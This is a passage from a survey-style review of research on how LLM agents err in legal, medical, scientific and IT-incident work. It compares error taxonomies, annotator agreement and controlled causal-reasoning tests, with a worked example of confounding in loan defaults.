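*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of American law, labels the steps of an argument separately from its conclusion. It uses 175 multiple-choice questions on civil procedure and supplies the relevant rules with each. The models have no tools, so the study tests reasoning rather than agents.

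A premise can contain a misinterpretation, an irrelevant point or a factual hallucination. The conclusion gets its own label, such as "wrong conclusion from false premises" or "right conclusion from incomplete premises". Misinterpretation was by far the most common premise error. In one question, Marla has moved to Denver for a two-year course and has no definite plan to leave. Many models answered that her legal home was still Montana because the course would end. But the legal test is whether she intends to stay "indefinitely", which means without a definite plan to leave. This misinterpretation is also terminology misuse, because the models gave "indefinitely" the wrong scope.

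The scheme distinguishes misinterpretation from hallucination by what an annotator needs to detect the error. An annotator can catch a hallucinated fact by checking it against the question, but can catch a misinterpretation only by comparing the response with an expert's answer. The automated evaluator, built on GPT-4o, still often confused the two.

According to this evaluator, GPT-4o answered 73.7% of the questions correctly but gave a fully correct argument for only 44.5%. The gap looks smaller when people do the labelling. For GPT-4 Turbo, the evaluator rated 72.5% of answers correct and 41.7% of arguments fully correct, while human annotators, who labelled responses to 30 of the questions, arrived at 60% and 50%. The evaluator flagged errors in 16 of the 120 steps that the annotators considered sound. At that rate, with four to five steps per argument, it would reject about half of all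 flawless arguments. One of the paper's examples looks like such a false alarm. The evaluator marks a step as wrong for describing Marla's intent as ambiguous, although Mishra and colleagues also call her plans ambiguous.

Adding the error definitions to the models' instructions raised Llama 3 8B's score by two to four percentage points under each of four prompting methods, a gain of at most seven answers on 175 questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose under two of the methods and fell under the other two.

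Four university students did the annotation with the expert answers in front of them, and three of them reached an average kappa of 0.82 on ten arguments from one model. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), a study of Vietnamese legal text, law students applied nine error types to 480 outputs and reached a kappa of 0.72 before discussing their differences. Students can evidently apply a legal codebook consistently, but neither figure measures what a practising lawyer would have added.

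### What specialists notice and miss

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) built a system that retrieves passages from research papers and has a language model answer questions from them. The system follows a fixed sequence of steps, which makes it simpler than an agent, and its model, Mixtral 8x7B, dates from 2023. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers and coded the faults in the answers. A model developer coded the same answers.

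One question was how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The answer correctly gave a place, a year and the number of faulty microphones. The developer coded it as "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing". The scientist also called it incomplete, but coded a chronological error as well, because the answer left out the main test, which had come first. Someone working only from the developer's codes might ask for longer answers and overlook the problem with the order of events.

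The three coders produced 49 distinct codes. The developer and the scientists shared 20, the scientists alone used 15 and the developer alone 14. With one developer and two scientists, some of these differences may be between individuals rather than professions. The chronological error was also unusual. When ten more scientists reviewed answers about their own papers, none reported a confused chronology and one reported a gap in the chronology.

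Those ten scientists reviewed the answers twice, first freely and then with a 34-question checklist. Without the checklist, all ten noticed misinterpretations of their papers, but only one noticed invented citation details, after seeing an error in their own name. With the checklist, eight found such details according to the results table, although the text lists only five. So even scientists reviewing answers about their own papers can overlook false citation details unless prompted to check them.

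This is a reason to have a specialist judge whether an answer gets the subject right, and to use a program or checklist to make sure that someone verifies the references. A developer is still needed for faults inside the system. In one case, the system reported that a paper did not state the design of a microphone array, even though that design was the paper's main subject. A scientist can see that the answer is wrong, but someone has to inspect the software to find out whether the search missed the passage or the model failed to use it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues left such faults off the checklist for this reason.

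The scientists found the checklist tiring, and few projects can afford to have specialists read everything. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, three experts labelled a sample of 50 traces, and an automated judge then extended the labels to all 800.

### Five stages of a clinical analysis

In medicine, *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent through a whole statistical study. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data from a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. In nine runs the agent proposed research questions, in another nine it wrote and carried out a plan, and in the last nine it carried out the researchers' plan. Reviewers compared its work with the original analysis, and an author of that analysis confirmed their checks.

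Each stage had its own standard, so the error rates are not strictly comparable. The counts for the third stage come from the run-by-run results.

| Stage | Runs | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing questions | 9 | 3 of 18 questions needed data that the file lacked |
| Writing a plan | 9 | No wrong choice of main method; at least 4 plans left the handling of a key variable unclear |
| Running the analysis | 18 | 1 run failed completely; 8 of the other 17 selected the wrong set of eyes; 5 of the 16 main estimates were at least 7% off |
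| Reporting the numbers | 17 | Nearly all matched the agent's own output; 1 did not mention a crash and rerun |
| Writing conclusions | 17 | 7 had minor problems and 2 had clinically important errors |

Most of the serious errors occurred in the intermediate steps, which a clinician reading the final text would be least likely to check. In six of the runs without a supplied plan, the agent used a strict inequality where the original rule included the boundary value, so it excluded the same 184 eyes each time. Repeating the run and comparing the results would therefore have seemed to confirm the incorrect result.

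Supplying a plan mostly fixed the selection of eyes but exposed a different process error. The plan excluded the number of injections from the statistical model and gave the reason, but all eight completed runs included it. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models copy a described pattern more reliably than they follow an instruction to leave something out. The agent did not reliably follow its own plans either. Two of its best plans led to two of its worst analyses, one of which crashed.

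An error in the code could also look like a different type of error in the conclusions. In one run, faulty code divided the patients' records into too many intervals and reversed the direction of a result. The agent then explained that patients with better initial vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time. Someone reading only the conclusion would classify this as hallucinated reasoning, but it is the code that needs to be fixed.

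This is also one of the few expert reviews that checked for causal language. Most summaries handled it well, and several stated that the data could not establish causes. One came close to a causal claim by describing an "independent treatment-level effect". Another recommended one drug as superior for improving vision, although the original study found no difference.

None of the 18 analysis runs tested whether the data met the statistical model's assumptions. When the researchers later asked for diagnostic checks, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs. The original analysis had also violated some of these assumptions, so a result that agrees with it may still be unsound. Because the study used one dataset and one agent, it is better evidence of how such errors arise than of how common they are.

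### Omissions and premature decisions

An answer that leaves something out often contains no false statement for a reviewer to find. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents working in health records, clinical reasoning caused most failures for nearly every model. The two models examined more closely seldom reached a wrong conclusion and more often left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Omitted answer points also made up 39.7% of the 11,909 errors in *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models without agent tools. In law, *Parthenon Law* (2026) lists missing facts and incomplete coverage among the five classes that dominated agents' errors in every practice area.

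An omission is a process error only if a rule required the missing step. Its classification also depends on whether the agent ever had the information. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), which covers 12,096 traces of agents using health records, has a separate label for cases where the agent saw a required result but failed to report it, which better search would not fix. Its annotation rules also do not count an error again when the agent merely repeats it.

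Ghosh and colleagues, whose survey of clinical-trial matching found overlapping labels in earlier studies, propose grouping errors by where they occur: in extracting information, in reasoning about it, or in keeping the explanation consistent with the answer. This removes one overlap, because a missed negation in a patient's record can no longer also be labelled "lack of knowledge". But their reasoning group still mixes causes with symptoms. It includes "premature decisions", in which a model decides whether a patient meets a criterion without the information the criterion requires, such as a specialist's opinion. The similarly named "premature closure" in law can occur when an agent has all the facts but stops weighing them too early, in which case it needs to read further rather than ask for more information.

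### Matching the schemes to the four errors

None of the five main schemes covered here has a category for mistaking correlation for causation. The study of Chinese medical models classes 17.1% of errors as "causal inference breakdowns", but it also describes these as "fractured causal reasoning chains", which may include any broken line of argument.

Terminology misuse is easier to find, though schemes often list it under another name. The scientists' scheme classes wrongly defined terms as hallucination. In one answer, the system expanded "BVI noise" (blade-vortex interaction, a sound made by rotor blades) as "boundary value problem" and based its explanation on that. In law, a process error can mean either that the agent misstated the court's procedure or that it skipped a step in its own work. The matches below are approximate, and some categories fit only partly.

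| Scheme | Causal misidentification | Terminology misuse | Process error | Hallucinated reasoning | Fits none of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, law | No separate category | Concept confusion; misstated elements | Omitted exceptions; wrong court steps; skipped reasoning steps; some tool-call errors | Invented sources and facts | Premature closure; self-contradiction; memory errors; confused parties |
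| Mishra and colleagues, law | No separate category | Part of misinterpretation | Incompletely applied rules, within misinterpretation | Factual hallucination | Irrelevant premises; right conclusions from false premises |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues, science | No separate category | Invented or wrongly defined terms | No separate category | Invented citations, data and equations | Incomplete answers; misread questions; poor synthesis; retrieval failures |
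| Wu and colleagues, medicine | Part of "spurious clinical claim" | No separate category | Code that departs from the plan; wrong cohort boundary; missing model checks | Confident explanations of faulty results | Identical plans across runs; faults from switching programming language; undisclosed rerun |
| Ghosh and colleagues, medicine | No separate category | No separate category | Some premature decisions | Reasoning that contradicts the supplied information | Missed patient data; mismatch between explanation and answer |

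## Annotation of agent traces across many kinds of task

The error schemes for law and medicine are each written in the terms of one profession, so they are hard to use elsewhere. Other researchers have built general taxonomies by annotating traces from coding, web research, customer service and other work. A developer can use these to compare agents that do very different jobs, but they usually put a mistaken cause and a misused term under the same label.

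### Fourteen failure modes for teams of agents

The best-known general scheme is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for teams of agents that divide a task among roles such as programmer, reviewer and tester. Expert annotators derived its 14 failure modes by open coding 150 traces. They then labelled 15 traces independently, revised the definitions where they disagreed, and reached an average kappa of 0.88.

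| Group | Share of labels | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
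| Checking the work | 23.5% | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

The shares come from 1,642 traces that a language model labelled, but the kappa measures agreement between people on only 15 traces. The rarer modes can have appeared only a few times in those 15, so the kappa is weak evidence that people would agree on them.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues also tested fixes on ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents. Clearer role definitions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points. Adding a step that checked the finished program against the user's overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. The second fix follows directly from the third group of failure modes, so the improvement is some evidence that the taxonomy helps in choosing fixes.

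### Every error, or only the decisive one

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) takes its categories largely from earlier research and sorts them into three groups: reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. Four annotators with software debugging experience marked every error they could find in 148 traces. They recorded each error's category, location, supporting evidence and impact (low, medium or high). They found 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace.

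About half of the scheme covers errors already in MAST, such as drifting from the goal or calling the same tool repeatedly. The new execution categories cover missing access keys, rate limits, timeouts and other faults in the software around the model, which a developer needs to separate from faults in the model's reasoning.

The traces came from web research and fixing bugs in code. In the coding runs, Deshpande and colleagues added rules, such as a limit on output length, to provoke errors. One label printed in the paper marks an agent's error in displaying a whole file listing when its instructions capped the output at 500 characters. The error counts therefore partly reflect how many extra rules the agents had to follow, and are a poor guide to how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

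Deshpande and colleagues then asked language models to find the same errors. An answer counted only if both the category and the location were right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. The result is from the first half of 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced all those tested. Some of the traces were also too long for the models to process at once, so the score partly measured how much text a model could handle.

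*AgentRx* lists every error in each trace but assigns a final category only to the critical failure. The dataset first covered 115 failed runs and now covers 170, drawn from customer service, cloud incidents, web tasks, coding and mathematics. Three annotators went through each trace twice. They first marked every failure, with a short description and a reason, then looked for the critical failure, which is the earliest one from which the agent never recovered.

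One trace shows why the second pass matters. A web-browsing agent could not read a PDF, so the agent in charge handed the job to a file-reading agent. That agent saved the paper in one folder and then tried to open a file that did not exist. An earlier dataset labelled the browsing agent as the cause of the run's failure. *AgentRx* classifies the browsing problem as a recovered error and the made-up file path as the critical failure.

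The nine categories are:

- failing to follow the instructions or plan
- inventing new information
- making an invalid tool call
- misinterpreting a tool's output
- planning for the wrong goal
- proceeding without information that the user never gave
- attempting something that no available tool can do
- hitting a safety or access block
- suffering a system failure

A checklist of three or four yes/no questions per category keeps the labels from overlapping. An error counts as an invalid tool call only if the tool reported a problem with the request itself, such as a missing field, and the annotator has ruled out a network fault and a login wall, which have their own categories. To separate a broken plan from a wrong one, the annotator asks whether the agent was pursuing the user's real goal. On 30 traces, the three annotators reached an average kappa of 0.89. They then froze the definitions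 and applied them to 45 traces from other datasets. Labelling took 20 to 24 minutes per trace and 62.5 hours in all.

Misread tool output accounted for a fifth to a third of the critical failures in every group of tasks. How often other categories occurred depended heavily on the setting. Missing information from the user caused a third of the customer-service failures and none of the web failures, while access blocks caused a fifth of the web failures and none in customer service.

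The checklist was more useful to people than to a model. On the customer-service traces, GPT-5 chose the right category 30.8% of the time without the checklist and 29.9% with it. With both the checklist and a list of the specific rules the agent had broken, it chose correctly 47% of the time. Even then, it failed to identify any case of missing user information, the most common category in those traces.

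### Error types from written explanations

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, used language models to draft the error categories. They ran three models from 2025 in two agent frameworks on 465 research questions, which gave 2,790 traces. They divided each trace into spans with one local aim, such as checking a source. Two language models proposed which spans contained harmful errors, and two human experts checked every proposal against the trace. They counted an error only when the agent committed to a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected its answer, so failed searches and abandoned guesses did not count.

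Three models then wrote free-text explanations of why each of these spans was wrong. An automated procedure grouped similar explanations, and the researchers refined the groups by hand into 18 types of fault in six families. Each error span received a label for one type of fault, and every span, faulty or not, received a label for one of eight stages of work, such as planning, retrieval or decision-making. Annotators can therefore record the stage at which an error occurred separately from its cause.

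Agents spent many spans on retrieval, but those spans had a much lower error rate than spans in which agents made a decision or wrote the final answer. Evidence gaps were the most common fault, yet traces with an evidence gap failed less often than traces with some rarer faults, including missed checks and anchoring (fixing on one candidate too early). A developer who fixed the most common faults first would therefore start in the wrong place. Errors also occurred in 36.9% of the successful traces.

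Because the faults began as models' explanations, they may omit problems that those models tend to miss. They also suit the tasks, since most concern whether a claim has evidence or whether a candidate answer meets the question's conditions, and both matter when an agent is searching for a name or a date.

### MAST in IT operations

Finding the cause of a computer outage is specialised work, so it is a good test of a general scheme. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, applied MAST to 310 traces from ITBench, in which an agent investigates incidents in a realistic computing environment. In the table, recall is the share of true causes that the agent named. The three models tested are all now old.

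| Model | Traces | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Sebin and colleagues conclude that errors cascade in the weaker models, with one early error leading to others. That may be right, but a count of labels can't establish it, because some of MAST's failure modes overlap and a long run in which the agent struggles gives an annotator more chances to apply each of them.

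Comparing failed runs with successful ones is more useful than looking at failed runs alone. Repeating steps, the most common failure mode in MAST's original data at 15.7% of labels, appeared in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps less when it failed than when it succeeded. Repetition often isn't an error in this domain, since an engineer will query the same metric several times to see whether a fix has taken effect.

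Incorrect verification separated the two groups best. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to the same three models, gives the rates: 66% of failed runs against 14% of successful ones for Gemini 3 Flash, 83% against 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% against 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Sebin and colleagues call Gemini's gap "a 52 percent increase", but it is 52 percentage points, or nearly five times the rate. (*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also lists how often each mode occurred in its own traces. Those figures are the same as MAST's original ones, so they are probably not a measurement of IT operations.)

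Sebin and colleagues advise developers to require hard evidence, such as a cleared alert, before an agent may finish. The advice is sensible, but the numbers support it less strongly than they appear to. If an agent checks and accepts a wrong diagnosis, its verification was incorrect almost by definition, so the label would follow from the failure and could not explain it. Sebin and colleagues also list incorrect verification as a fatal flaw in one place and a recoverable one in another.

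The larger problem is that these agents' whole job is to find causes, and none of MAST's 14 modes is for naming the wrong one. Suppose a failed network link slows both a database and a website, and the agent blames the database. An annotator using MAST could record that the agent did not verify its answer properly, but the developer would not learn that the agent had mistaken one symptom for the cause of another.

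### Different errors under one label

The same thing happens in the loan review. The table lists the nearest label for each of the review's four errors, based on the published definitions.

| Error | MAST | TRAIL | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers "lower" defaults | Incorrect verification, at best | Tool output misinterpretation | Misinterpretation of tool output |
| EBITDA as cash | Incorrect verification, at best | Tool output misinterpretation | Misinterpretation of tool output |
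| Late ownership check | Disobeying the task specification | Instruction non-compliance | Instruction/plan adherence failure |
| Missing covenant | Incorrect verification, at best | Text-only hallucination | Invention of new information |

TRAIL and AgentRx handle the process error and the invented covenant well. Both put the causal error and the misused term in the same category, because in each case the agent received correct data and drew the wrong conclusion from it. But the agent needs a comparison of similar borrowers to fix the causal error, and the bank's definition of available cash to fix the misused term. A third of the critical failures in AgentRx's cloud incidents fall under misread output, and that label doesn't show how many were causal errors.

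Most general schemes share this limitation because they are organised around the agent's loop of reasoning, acting and reading results. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), for example, sorts failures by whether they appear in reasoning, control flow or action, so it would class both errors as reasoning failures.

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, found the same pattern across the field. They merged every error category named in 27 papers, more than 60 in all, into six clusters: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and faults in the tests. None of the six covers errors about the subject matter.

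Albayaydh and colleagues find it reassuring that separate teams arrived at similar divisions. This is some evidence that the divisions are real, but the teams were not always independent. For example, *Diagnosing with Insights* drew on MAST to define its categories. Schemes can also converge because their makers studied similar tasks. Albayaydh and colleagues acknowledge that another team might have drawn the boundaries differently.

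### General and domain categories

General categories are useful because they allow comparison. If every team invents its own labels, nobody can tell whether a legal agent and a coding agent share a weakness, or whether a new model follows instructions better than earlier ones. AgentRx's categories were consistent enough across settings to show that misread output is a problem in nearly all of them. General categories can also be found from fewer traces than detailed ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) draws random samples from 3,211 labelled failures by teams of agents. Samples of 50 traces contained every broad category and 81% of the 26 detailed labels. Reaching 99% of the detailed labels took 2,000 traces.

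That is also a reason to look further, because two of the slowest labels to appear, misreading a tool's output and treating two different answers as equivalent, are the sort of error that matters in specialised work. The sampling could only recover labels already on the list, so 2,000 is an optimistic figure for someone starting without a list.

A general scheme can have gaps even on its makers' own data. When AgentRx's automated version labelled 1,022 of MAST's traces, 7.6% received a label with no counterpart in MAST. The kinds of failure can also depend on how a team is set up. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep private records and finds that three of MAST's 14 modes, including lost conversation history, no longer arise. Other failures appear instead, such as never discovering that another agent has the needed skill.

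Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), some of whom created MAST, now argue for domain categories because they identify what to fix. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* points out that no list written in advance would include errors such as a programming agent using a greedy strategy (taking the best immediate option at each step) on a problem that requires dynamic programming, or a science agent producing a result that breaks a physical law even though its arithmetic is consistent.

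Their system, AdaMAST, reads an agent's traces and writes a taxonomy for that agent. It sorts each error type by the repair it needs:

- System-level errors need a change to the software around the agents.
- Role-specific errors need a change to one agent's job.
- Domain-specific errors need added knowledge of the task.

Four language models then label new traces using the draft taxonomy. AdaMAST accepts the draft only if the models' labels agree well enough. Otherwise, it merges, adds or redefines types and repeats the test. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues caution that passing this test shows that the types are usable but doesn't show that they are correct.

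To find out how much the resulting taxonomies had in common, they measured the overlap between those for six domains with the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap between two taxonomies is the number of error types found in both divided by the number found in either, and it averaged 0.14. Two taxonomies of 20 types each would have that overlap if they shared five. The paper argues that if a general checklist were enough, the system would keep producing it.

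The low overlap may partly reflect subject knowledge, but each taxonomy can also include types tied to the roles in a particular team, and those would differ even between two teams doing the same work. In a better test, a panel of language models labelled TRAIL's traces once with AdaMAST's types and once with TRAIL's own, and Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues compared both sets of labels with the experts'. Kappa was 0.68 with AdaMAST's types and 0.52 with TRAIL's. This comparison covers only the broad area of each failure, so it doesn't show whether the narrower types were right.

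When a coding agent used a taxonomy to check its own work, it solved 70% of the tasks with AdaMAST and 68% with the older scheme, MAST. That gap is smaller than the argument for replacing MAST would suggest. In coding, at least, most of the benefit seems to come from having any sensible list of errors. Domain-specific error types may help more in fields such as finance and law, where agents break rules that a general list does not contain, but this experiment did not test those fields.

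### Separating the mistake from its impact

A team can use both kinds of category by giving each error more than one label. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) proposes recording the kind of mistake and its impact separately. The mistake can be a wrong tool, a wrong argument (an input to a tool), a missed constraint, a misread observation or a failure to recover. The impact can be an unsafe side effect, a privacy leak, a wrong final state, an unnecessary cost or nothing.

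In the loan review, the EBITDA error has the worst impact, because the bank approves a loan that its policy forbids. The causal error wastes a relationship manager's time. The late ownership check does no harm if the owners are respectable but could be very serious if they are under sanctions, even though the agent made the same mistake in either case. TRAIL's low, medium and high ratings would show how serious each error is, but not what kind of damage it does.

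Impact can be compared across professions, since a wrong final state means much the same thing in a bank and a hospital. The label for the kind of mistake can then be as specialised as the work requires. Mazaheri and Mazaheri keep this label general, so the causal error and the misused term both count as misread observations, and an invented covenant has no obvious category.

AgentAtlas also has a longer list of nine failure categories. It differs substantially from AgentRx's list, though Mazaheri and Mazaheri describe it as the same list with minor changes in wording. AgentAtlas adds categories for looping, contaminated memory and trusting malicious content, and drops AgentRx's category for inventing new information. Anyone comparing results from the two should check the definitions first.

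Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tested how much a list of labels affects the labelling. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 400 short traces with known errors, and eight other models diagnosed them. When given the nine categories, the models matched the intended label 69% to 95% of the time. In a second test, the models described each error in their own words, and a simple program, with a model as backup, converted the descriptions into categories. These matched the intended label 54% to 62% of the time. Some of the drop comes from the conversion, and no person checked the intended labels.

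A lower match does not necessarily mean a worse diagnosis. A model that wrote "used EBITDA where the policy requires cash after tax and investment" would have explained the loan error better than any of the nine categories could, but the program would still have had to assign that explanation to one of them. AgentRx's checklist includes a tenth option, to be used sparingly, that lets the annotator name a new category when none of the others fits. The entries under that option would be a good place for a team starting in a specialised field to look for the domain-specific error types it needs.

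## Controlled tests of causal errors

The expert reviews and general error lists provide little information about how often agents misidentify causes. Even FinGAIA's example of a causal error is a failed search for a company. Controlled tests are more informative because the researchers create the problem, for instance by overloading a server or simulating a population, so they know the true cause and can check whether the agent found it.

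### Confounding and adjustment

A confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two can rise and fall together even when neither affects the other. In the loan review, the likely confounder was firm size. Suppose a bank has 2,000 borrowers, half large firms and half small, and gives most of its relationship managers to the large ones.

| | With a manager | Without a manager |
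|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 18 of 900 default (2%) | 2 of 100 default (2%) |
| Small firms | 10 of 100 default (10%) | 90 of 900 default (10%) |
| All firms | 28 of 1,000 default (2.8%) | 92 of 1,000 default (9.2%) |

Having a manager does not change how often firms of either size default, yet firms with managers default less than a third as often as firms without them.

The raw rates in the last row are values of $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of outcome $y$ among the cases where $x$ happens to hold. To decide whether to hire more managers, the bank needs $P(y \mid do(x))$, the probability of $y$ if the bank sets $x$ itself. When a recorded factor $z$ accounts for all the confounding, the adjustment formula gives this from ordinary records:

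$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

The formula takes the default rate within each size of firm and weights it by that size's share of all borrowers. With a manager, this gives 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%, and the sum without a manager is identical. The raw rate with a manager uses the same default rates but weights them by each size's share of the firms that already have managers, which gives 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.028. A bank that trusted the raw rates would expect to cut defaults from 120 to 56 by giving every firm a manager, but it would still have 120 defaults.

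The answer depends on the choice of $z$. If the bank also favours firms with cautious owners but keeps no record of caution, adjusting for size leaves some of the confounding. Adjusting for the wrong factor can also create an error. If managers help small firms grow into large ones, size is partly a result of having a manager, and adjusting for it hides some of the benefit. An agent can therefore go wrong by adjusting for the wrong factors or by making a mistake in the calculation.

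### Wrong causes in cloud outages

The most detailed scheme for causal errors comes from IT operations. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave language models the alerts from 300 deliberately caused faults in two online applications and asked for the three most likely root causes of each. They ran 48,000 diagnoses with six open models, using two agent designs, ReAct and Plan-and-Execute, and a baseline. The Plan-and-Execute agent wrote a plan first and revised it as results came in. The baseline model received everything at once and answered without tools.

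The tools let an agent look up a component, its neighbours and the paths between components on a map of the system. They did not let it write code, so that programming mistakes would not be counted as reasoning mistakes.

The best model, Qwen 3 32B, included the right component and type of fault among its three guesses in at most 36% of cases for the simpler application and 9% for the harder one, compared with 6% and 0.4% for random guessing. Tools did not reliably help agents find the cause, but they helped some agents describe a path by which the fault could have spread. A path counted as valid if it existed on the map, whether or not the fault had travelled along it. On the simpler application, Llama 3.3 gave a valid path in 61% of cases without tools and 78% with Plan-and-Execute, while its accuracy on the cause stayed at 29%.

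Riddell and colleagues derived 16 reasoning failures by open coding 30 outputs and then revising the list over seven rounds of 20 more.

| Group | Failure | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert or reading that is not in the data |
| General | Temporal misordering | Names a cause that began after its effect |
| General | Spurious causal attribution | Asserts a causal link that neither the alerts nor the map supports |
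| General | Evidential insufficiency | Relies on real evidence that is too weak for the claim |
| General | Anchoring bias | Settles on one explanation early and neglects the others |
| General | Invalid inference pattern | Commits a logical fallacy |
| General | Internal contradiction | Makes statements that cannot all be true |
| Specific to root causes | Metric interpretation error | Misreads a measurement, such as taking falling memory use for a leak |
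| Specific to root causes | Confused provenance | Blames the component that reported the symptom |
| Specific to root causes | Unjustified instance specificity | Blames one copy of a service without evidence that singles it out |
| Specific to root causes | Arbitrary evidence selection | Pursues some alerts over earlier or more frequent ones for no reason |
| Procedural | Failure to update belief | Keeps a claim after a tool result has contradicted it |
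| Procedural | Simulation or role confusion | Treats an imagined tool result as real |
| Procedural | Excessive speculation | Speculates at length instead of checking |
| Procedural | Repetition or failure to resume | Repeats its plan without making progress |
| Procedural | Arithmetic or aggregation error | Miscalculates a figure that affects the diagnosis |

Three of these are causal errors in the narrow sense. In an example of confused provenance, a web service logs "an error occurred in a downstream service" and the agent names the web service as the root cause. In an example of temporal misordering, memory problems begin at 12:15 and the agent blames a backup that started at 12:20. In an example of spurious causal attribution, the agent blames a busy machine for slow data deliveries on the grounds that it hosts the slow service, but the map shows no such connection. A guess that fits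 both the map and the alerts does not count as an error, even if it is wrong.

MAST had no causal label for the earlier case of an agent that blames a database for a failed network link, but these rules provide one. If the database's log mentions a lost connection, the agent has confused the provenance of the symptom. If nothing in the alerts points to the link, the likelier label is evidential insufficiency, and the engineers may need to improve the monitoring more than the agent.

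GPT-5 labelled 3,073 of the traces and found about five failures in each. The most common group of failures consisted of fabricated evidence, insufficient evidence, temporal misordering and spurious attribution. Temporal misordering was more frequent in the Qwen models. Confused provenance varied little between models or agent designs, which Riddell and colleagues take as a sign that all of the models lacked diagnostic knowledge. Two of the researchers checked the labels on only 30 traces and reached a kappa of 0.92.

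The failures that best predicted a wrong diagnosis were anchoring, repetition, arbitrary evidence selection and failure to update a belief. Each was associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in correct answers. None of the three causal failures was among them, and runs with confused provenance were correct more often than usual. Confused provenance could still be harmful, because a run counted as correct if any of its three guesses was right, and as containing confused provenance if any guess showed it. A run with a correct first guess and confused provenance only in the third therefore received both marks. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often added weak guesses to fill the list. Their judge also had to record which failures affected the first guess, and analysing only that guess would be a fairer test.

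The judge's instructions also mention the correct answer as context, which may have made the judge more likely to find faults in incorrect diagnoses.

The researchers also withheld one kind of alert at a time. Agents were worse at locating the fault without alerts about measurements such as memory use. They often did better without alerts about calls between services, apparently because those alerts led them to fixate on which service called which and overlook other connections, such as two services sharing a machine.

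All six models are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the error definitions will probably stay useful longer than the measured rates. Some of the models barely worked as agents. For example, 87% of Qwen 3 4B's Plan-and-Execute runs ended in an execution error.

Each of these tests also has exactly one fault, whereas real outages may have several. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses real incidents, taken from reports that engineers at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub published after fixing a problem. Two annotators extracted the stated cause from each report and removed any sentence in the summary that revealed it. Their agreement (kappa) on the main fields was about 0.9 for the Microsoft and Google reports but only 0.63 to 0.64 for GitHub and Atlassian, even though they only had to find a cause already stated in the report. The answer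 key also depends on the engineers' diagnoses being correct, which nobody can confirm by repeating the outage.

### Choosing a comparison and computing it

The cloud tests involve hardly any statistics, so they cannot show whether an agent would have adjusted for the size of the firm in the loan example. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, present CausalPitfalls, which has 75 questions and 75 simulated datasets. They cover six kinds of problem:

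- confounding and biased selection
- experiments and the size of effects
- what would have happened otherwise
- indirect effects
- working out which variable causes which
- whether a result holds in another population

The 75 questions consist of 15 core questions in five versions each. The easiest version names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Models answered either directly from the raw data or by writing code and interpreting its results. The hints remove most of the need to choose a comparison, and the code removes most of the arithmetic, so together they help separate the two skills. The table gives the scores of o4-mini, the best of the ten models.

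| Version of the question | Direct answer | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest, with the method named | 60.7% | 56.7% |
| Hardest, with no hints | 17.8% | 32.8% |

The model scored 24 points lower when it had to choose the method itself, even with code to do the arithmetic. When it knew the method, it still missed over 40% of the marks on the easiest questions. Some of those marks may be unrelated to causal reasoning, because the easiest questions also ask for confidence intervals and a recommendation.

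For some of the stronger models, writing code helped most with confounding, where it raised GPT-4.1's score from 17% to 47% and o4-mini's from 41% to 62%. It hardly helped with counterfactual questions, on which no model scored above 19% with or without code. Weaker models often wrote code that failed, and Mistral 7B's average score fell from 14% to 8%.

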